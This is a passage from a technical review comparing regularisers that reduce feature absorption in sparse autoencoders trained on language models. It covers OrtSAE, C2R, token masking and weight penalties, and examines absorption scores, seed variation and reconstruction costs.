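where $A$ is the sum of the parent's squared strengths on tokens without the child, and $B$ is the sum of the child's squared strengths. Jin and colleagues state this as a condition: the norms discourage absorption only above this value. They checked it on 4,555 pairs of latents from SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, and 88.1% of the pairs were above it. The median ratio of $A$ to $B$ was about 82, which puts the lowest point at a $\delta$ of about 0.10. For a typical pair, the batch norms alone would therefore leave a little absorption in place.

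The gate removes this remaining preference because it is zero when there is no absorption. It also accounts for most of the increase in loss in the example. If the sum of the norms stayed at 14.5, the gated loss would still rise from 0 to 7.2 with complete absorption, close to the actual 7.6. In this idealised case, C2R is largely an OrtSAE penalty that penalises active latents more heavily.

That extra weighting may still be useful. Jin and colleagues argue that a uniform penalty can push new or rare latents away from a good direction before they have settled, while C2R barely affects them. C2R's lower share of dead latents, 0.9% compared with 4.6% for OrtSAE, fits this argument.

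An ablation shows why the gate has to be selective. Removing it lowered absorption slightly, from 0.059 to 0.052, but also lowered the score for preserving the language model's predictions from 0.963 to 0.844, where 1 is perfect. Applying the penalty to all pairs instead of nearest neighbours lowered absorption further, to 0.026, but made the decoder directions far more alike than in an ordinary SAE. A regulariser can therefore achieve a low absorption score by damaging the dictionary.

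### Five seeds at one sparsity level

Jin and colleagues trained each design five times on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and $k=100$. OrtSAE, C2R and Matryoshka all used BatchTopK. The table gives averages, with 95% confidence intervals for absorption.

| Design | Absorption | Similarity to nearest neighbour | Predictions preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.333 | 0.9621 |
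| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 0.104 | 0.9615 |
| C2R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 0.099 | 0.9628 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 0.187 | 0.9597 |

This is the best evidence that regularisers reduce absorption. The intervals for OrtSAE and C2R are both far below BatchTopK's. The OrtSAE result is also a replication by a separate group, which was presenting a competing method and had no reason to favour OrtSAE.

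The intervals for OrtSAE and C2R overlap, so the experiment does not show which is better. Jin and colleagues describe C2R as the best on absorption in these runs, but their own table shows that Matryoshka clearly had the least. Elsewhere they exclude Matryoshka SAEs from the ranking, saying that they sacrifice reconstruction. The loss was small, at 0.0024 on the prediction score.

C2R also reduced absorption in BatchTopK SAEs at $k$ values of 60, 80 and 120. Absorption depends strongly on the penalty's coefficient. At a fifth of the chosen strength, absorption in a single run was 0.135, compared with 0.199 without the penalty and 0.059 at full strength. At double strength it fell to 0.043, but the prediction score dropped to 0.952. Jin and colleagues chose the strongest setting that did not harm reconstruction on Gemma, and someone using another model or L0 might have to tune the coefficient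 again.

### Other data, models and backbones

Single runs in other settings mostly agree with the five-seed result. All of these used BatchTopK as the base and $k=100$.

| Setting | BatchTopK | OrtSAE | C2R | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.109 | 0.035 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, twice the training text | 0.215 | 0.106 | 0.065 | 0.024 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, more varied text | 0.192 | 0.063 | 0.040 | 0.016 |
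| Llama 3 8B, layer 20 | 0.147 | 0.098 | 0.041 | 0.035 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 20 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

C2R had less absorption than OrtSAE in every row, so it probably has a modest advantage, although the five-seed comparison could not establish one. Matryoshka had the least absorption everywhere except on Qwen, where the ordinary SAE had so little that the comparison is nearly meaningless. Either Qwen's SAEs avoid absorption or the first-letter test does not detect it in that model, and nobody has investigated which.

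Jin and colleagues describe C2R as suitable for any architecture, and they tested this by adding it to three other backbones on layer 12 of Gemma:

- On TopK, absorption fell from 0.268 to 0.075.
- On AbsTopK, which allows negative activations, it fell from 0.141 to 0.085.
- On OrtSAE, it fell from 0.061 to 0.052.

Reconstruction did not get worse in any of the three. These results come without intervals, but the five-seed experiment implies that two single runs need to differ by roughly 0.04 to 0.08 in absorption before the difference is reliable, depending on how Jin and colleagues calculated their intervals. The gain on TopK is far above that range, the gain on AbsTopK is within it, and the gain on OrtSAE is far below it. The last result is unsurprising if C2R and OrtSAE work mainly through the same mechanism.

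All three tests used $k=100$, so they don't show whether the benefit on these backbones holds at low L0, where absorption is worst. The backbones are also similar, in that each caps the number of active latents and none penalises activation strength. Jin and colleagues did not try C2R on a ReLU, gated or JumpReLU SAE. ReLU and gated SAEs matter most here because even slight absorption lowers their L1 penalty, while the gate in C2R, like the OrtSAE penalty, is weakest when absorption is slight.

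They also did not add C2R to a Matryoshka SAE, although this is the obvious way to look for a further reduction. Nesting raises the loss when a general latent stays off, and C2R raises it when two latents share a direction. It is unknown whether their benefits add up.

C2R could also do harm where two real features of the language model point in similar directions, because the gate cannot distinguish such a pair from a parent and an absorbing child. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this risk and leave it to further study.

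### Hiding tokens during training

Narayanaswamy and colleagues change the training text instead of the loss. They replace each token with "..." at a probability of 0.3 before running the language model on the text, then train the SAE as usual on the resulting activations. Removing tokens changes the context of the remaining ones, which should stop the SAE from relying on words that merely tend to occur together.

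This reasoning doesn't fit the first-letter task well. The word "short" starts with S in any context, so the child feature ("short") still implies the parent feature ("starts with S") when neighbouring words are masked. Masking could weaken absorption that depends on context, such as when a latent for a phrase absorbs a latent for its topic, but the absorption score tests single words.

According to the abstract, masking improves robustness "across SAE architectures and sparsity levels". The experiments don't support the claim about architectures, because they all used the same one, a Matryoshka SAE with BatchTopK. Every SAE also had only 4,096 latents. Matryoshka nesting and small width both reduce absorption, so masking had relatively little left to remove.

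The paper reports absorption on a scale where higher is better. At an L0 of 20 on Gemma 2 2B, for instance, the score rose from 90.8 to 94.6. The table converts these figures to the raw scores used elsewhere, for which lower is better.

| L0 | Gemma 2 2B, no masking | Gemma 2 2B, masking | Pythia-160M, no masking | Pythia-160M, masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.092 | 0.054 | 0.139 | 0.115 |
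| 40 | 0.026 | 0.012 | 0.084 | 0.066 |
| 80 | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.054 | 0.036 |
| 160 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.026 | 0.020 |

On Pythia, masking reduced absorption at every L0. On Gemma, it reduced absorption at 20 and 40, increased it at 80, and barely changed it at 160. Narayanaswamy and colleagues give no intervals and do not mention repeated seeds. If these SAEs vary as much between seeds as the Matryoshka SAEs in the C2R experiment, differences of less than about 0.02 could easily be noise. Only the improvements at an L0 of 20 are larger than that, and the one on Pythia is only slightly larger.

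Two patterns make it more likely that the effect at low L0 is real. All four changes on Pythia are in the same direction. Absorption on Pythia at an L0 of 20 also fell steadily as the masking rate rose, from 0.139 without masking to 0.126, 0.115 and 0.104 at rates of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The variance explained fell too, from 72.2% without masking to 69.5% at the highest rate.

Masking may reduce absorption simply by raising L0 on ordinary text, which is a simpler explanation than broken co-occurrence. BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents over a batch. If that average is 20 and the 30% of positions that contain "..." need only 5 latents each, the remaining positions would get about 26. With the threshold from such training, the SAE could still use more than 20 latents per token on unmasked text. A higher L0 reduces absorption by itself, most strongly when L0 is low, where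 masking helped. Measuring L0 on unmasked text would test this explanation, but the paper lists only the nominal values.

Masking is the only one of the three methods tested for brittleness on new text. On the eight shifted datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, average AUC rose with masking by 1.48% on Pythia and 2.4% on Gemma. These results cover only an L0 of 20 and again lack seed intervals, and probes on the raw activations still did better. If masking does raise the true L0, that could also explain some of this gain, since Kantamneni and colleagues found that a higher L0 improved probes on familiar text.

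Narayanaswamy and colleagues planned to extend the tests to larger models, but no later version of the paper seems to have appeared. In *Beyond Sparsity*, Pan, Wang and Lei propose a related idea, denoising training, to reduce redundancy among latents.

### Gains on probing, SCR and TPP

All three papers also report results on other SAEBench tests. Chanin's noise thresholds roughly indicate how large a gain must be to exceed noise, although they come from a different SAE and don't include variation from retraining.

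The masking results give 24 comparisons (three tests, four L0 values and two models). Assuming that the probing scores use one latent and the SCR and TPP scores use ten, five gains and no losses exceed the thresholds. Four of the five gains are on SCR, the test that Chanin found least trustworthy. The largest, on Pythia at an L0 of 160, is due in large part to an unusually low baseline. The unmasked SAE had an SCR of 0.084, while the other three unmasked SAEs scored about 0.20 to 0.26. The fifth gain is on Gemma at an L0 of 40, where masking raised probing accuracy from 0.733 to 0.773. Masking slightly lowered probing accuracy at the other three L0 values on Gemma. No TPP change comes close to its threshold.

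C2R raised SCR from 0.035 to 0.105 at $k=100$, an increase of more than twice Chanin's threshold. It raised TPP from 0.005 to 0.023, less than half the increase needed to distinguish it from noise. At layer 20, OrtSAE raised SCR by 0.014 on Gemma, which is below the threshold, and by 0.048 on Llama, which is above it. OrtSAE did about as well as BatchTopK on probing and RAVEL.

These scores provide little evidence for any of the regularisers. The absorption results for OrtSAE and C2R are stronger evidence because the effects are large relative to a measured spread between seeds.

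### Other regularisers of 2025 and 2026

A very low absorption score can come from a high L0 alone. *Time-Aware Feature Selection* (Li and Ren, 2025) proposes adaptive temporal masking, which tracks how strongly each latent fires and how much it affects the reconstruction, then randomly switches off the less important latents during training. On Gemma 2 2B, the method had an absorption score of 0.007, compared with 0.140 for TopK and 0.011 for JumpReLU. But its SAE had an L0 of 3,280, a fifth of all its latents, while the TopK SAE had an L0 of 40. A plain ReLU SAE in the same table, with an L0 of 8,724, had an absorption score of only 0.016. The SAEs were also trained on 5 million tokens, a hundredth of the amount in the OrtSAE and C2R experiments. The comparison provides no evidence that the method itself reduces absorption.

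*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds a loss that uses the order of tokens in a text. The resulting SAE had an absorption score of 0.24, compared with 0.22 for a Matryoshka SAE, with a spread of 0.16 for both. The temporal loss did not reduce absorption, and the slight increase is well within the spread.

Several other methods may improve latents without showing any effect on absorption. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) trains a small second SAE to rebuild the main SAE's decoder directions, and penalises the main SAE for directions that are easy to rebuild. The penalty targets a direction that blends several others, even if it is not very close to any one of them. On GPT-2 large, with BatchTopK and an L0 of 64, the penalty lowered the average correlation between different latents' firing by 7.5% and raised an automated interpretation score from 0.230 to 0.248. It also increased reconstruction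 error by 9.3%.

Lower correlation between latents is poor evidence against absorption, because absorption also lowers it by keeping a parent latent off when it would otherwise fire with its child. The size of the 7.5% reduction is also doubtful, because it is relative to one ordinary SAE with an average correlation of 0.00227, and four other ordinary SAEs averaged 0.00215. If Levinson measured them the same way, the reduction relative to those four is only about 2%.

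A stronger penalty backfired on both GPT-2 large and Gemma 2 9B, increasing the correlations as well as the reconstruction error. Levinson attributes this to the penalty forcing directions apart even where the language model's own features are related. Jin and colleagues acknowledge the same risk for C2R. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) applies an even more general penalty to TopK SAEs, summing the squared overlaps between all pairs of decoder directions.

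*Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) tested TopK SAEs on image encoders more systematically than most studies of language models. One of its two penalties applies L1 to latents that have positive pre-activations but miss the top $k$. The penalty made the images that activate a latent more similar to one another in all 18 combinations of three encoders, two image collections and $k$ values of 32, 64 and 128, each run with three seeds. Reconstruction stayed about the same.

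That measure would not reveal absorption either, since a "starts with S" latent that fails to fire on "short" can still respond to very similar inputs. The penalty could also make absorption worse. If the parent latent narrowly misses the top $k$ on "short", the penalty pushes its pre-activation towards zero, which an ordinary TopK SAE does not do. This would train the encoder not to respond to that word at all.

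### Penalising the weights

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* is the only one of these papers to apply a regulariser to TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at several sparsity levels, with $k$ from 40 to 320. The regulariser adds the squared size of the encoder and decoder weights to the loss. Because the decoder directions have a fixed length, the penalty in effect acts only on the encoder. The SAEs had 16,384 latents and were trained on layer 3 of Pythia-70M.

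The paper measures sharing between seeds for TopK only. At every $k$, the share of live latents that met the strict matching rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. That is a much larger improvement than most studies of seeds report, but it came with a large loss of latents. At $k=40$, nine out of ten were lost, leaving 1,699.

Losing latents may itself explain the improvement. Paulo and Belrose found that narrower SAEs share more of their latents across seeds, and the regularised SAE is effectively narrow. The paper itself suggests that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn mostly similar features, but does not train one. Any future absorption test would have the same confound, because narrower SAEs also absorb less.

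Steering, which adds a latent's direction to the language model's activations to change its output, succeeded in 13.0% of attempts with the penalty and 6.3% without. However, the test included only latents for which a language model had produced a valid explanation. All 300 sampled latents in the ordinary SAE met this condition, but only 185 of 300 did in the regularised one. Counting the other 115 as failures would lower the regularised SAE's success rate to 8.0% and remove most of the gain.

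The effect also depended on the architecture. In TopK SAEs, the penalty left a core of latents whose encoder and decoder directions matched closely, along with many dead latents. In BatchTopK SAEs, it somewhat worsened the match overall and produced no such core. These backbones differ only in how they allocate active latents, so results for C2R or masking may not carry over to untested backbones.

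### What the tests cover

The table shows which combinations have evidence, and its middle columns give the change in absorption. "Not measured" means researchers trained the combination but did not measure absorption, and "not tested" means none of these studies trained it.

| Regulariser | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | ReLU, gated, JumpReLU | L0 range | Models | Seeds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
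| OrtSAE | Not tested | 0.191 → 0.082 | Not tested | Not tested | 25–130 | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B | 5 at L0 100 | 4–11% more training time, up to 4.6% dead latents |
| C2R | 0.268 → 0.075 | 0.191 → 0.066 | Not tested | Not tested | 60–120 on BatchTopK, 100 on TopK | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B | 5 on BatchTopK at L0 100 | Slightly more training time, 0.9% dead latents |
| Masking | Not tested | Not tested | 0.092 → 0.054 at L0 20, 0.010 → 0.027 at L0 80 (Gemma) | Not tested | 20–160 | Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M | None reported | Slightly worse reconstruction at low L0 |
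| Weight penalty | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not tested | 40–320 | Pythia-70M | 3 on TopK | About 90% of latents lost on TopK at L0 40 |
| Second-SAE penalty | Not tested | Not measured | Not tested | Not measured (JumpReLU only) | 64 and 100 | GPT-2 large, Gemma 2 9B | None for the penalised SAE | 8–9% more reconstruction error |
| L1 on latents outside the top k | Not measured | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 32–128 | Three image encoders | 3 | Little or none |

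The column for ReLU, gated and JumpReLU SAEs contains no absorption results. Levinson tried the second-SAE penalty on JumpReLU SAEs, but chose BatchTopK for the main experiments because it reconstructed better. Delisle and Tan added an L1 term to gated SAEs to make their latents agree across seeds, but did not measure absorption.

### Whether any regulariser helps consistently

No regulariser has been shown to help across the main SAE architectures. C2R comes closest. It substantially reduced absorption on TopK and BatchTopK, and probably on AbsTopK, without noticeably worsening reconstruction. These tests covered two language models and two layers of one of them. OrtSAE has been tested over a wider range of L0 values and independently replicated, but only on BatchTopK. For a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 between about 25 and 130, either penalty is very likely to reduce absorption, and C2R probably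 reduces it slightly more.

There is little evidence outside that range. Neither method has results near the L0 of 200 to 250 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated as correct for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Absorption is lower there, so the benefit would probably be smaller. Masking does not help consistently even on the one backbone it was tested with, since its effect on Gemma changed direction between an L0 of 40 and 80.

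A Matryoshka SAE is still the better choice for someone who wants the least absorption and can choose the architecture. The regularisers are more attractive when reconstruction matters, or when hedging in the inner groups of a Matryoshka SAE would be a problem. But *Broken Latents* showed in a toy model that an orthogonality penalty would not necessarily cure hedging either.

It is also unclear whether reducing absorption would reduce brittleness. Neither the OrtSAE nor the C2R experiments tested probes on shifted text or measured how many latents recur across seeds. Recurrence may not improve. In the earlier example, two latents jointly rebuild the dominant direction PC1, each at 60° to it, and have a cosine similarity of −0.5 with each other. C2R does not penalise negative similarities, and OrtSAE penalises only the most similar neighbour, so both would leave this seed-dependent pair in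 place.
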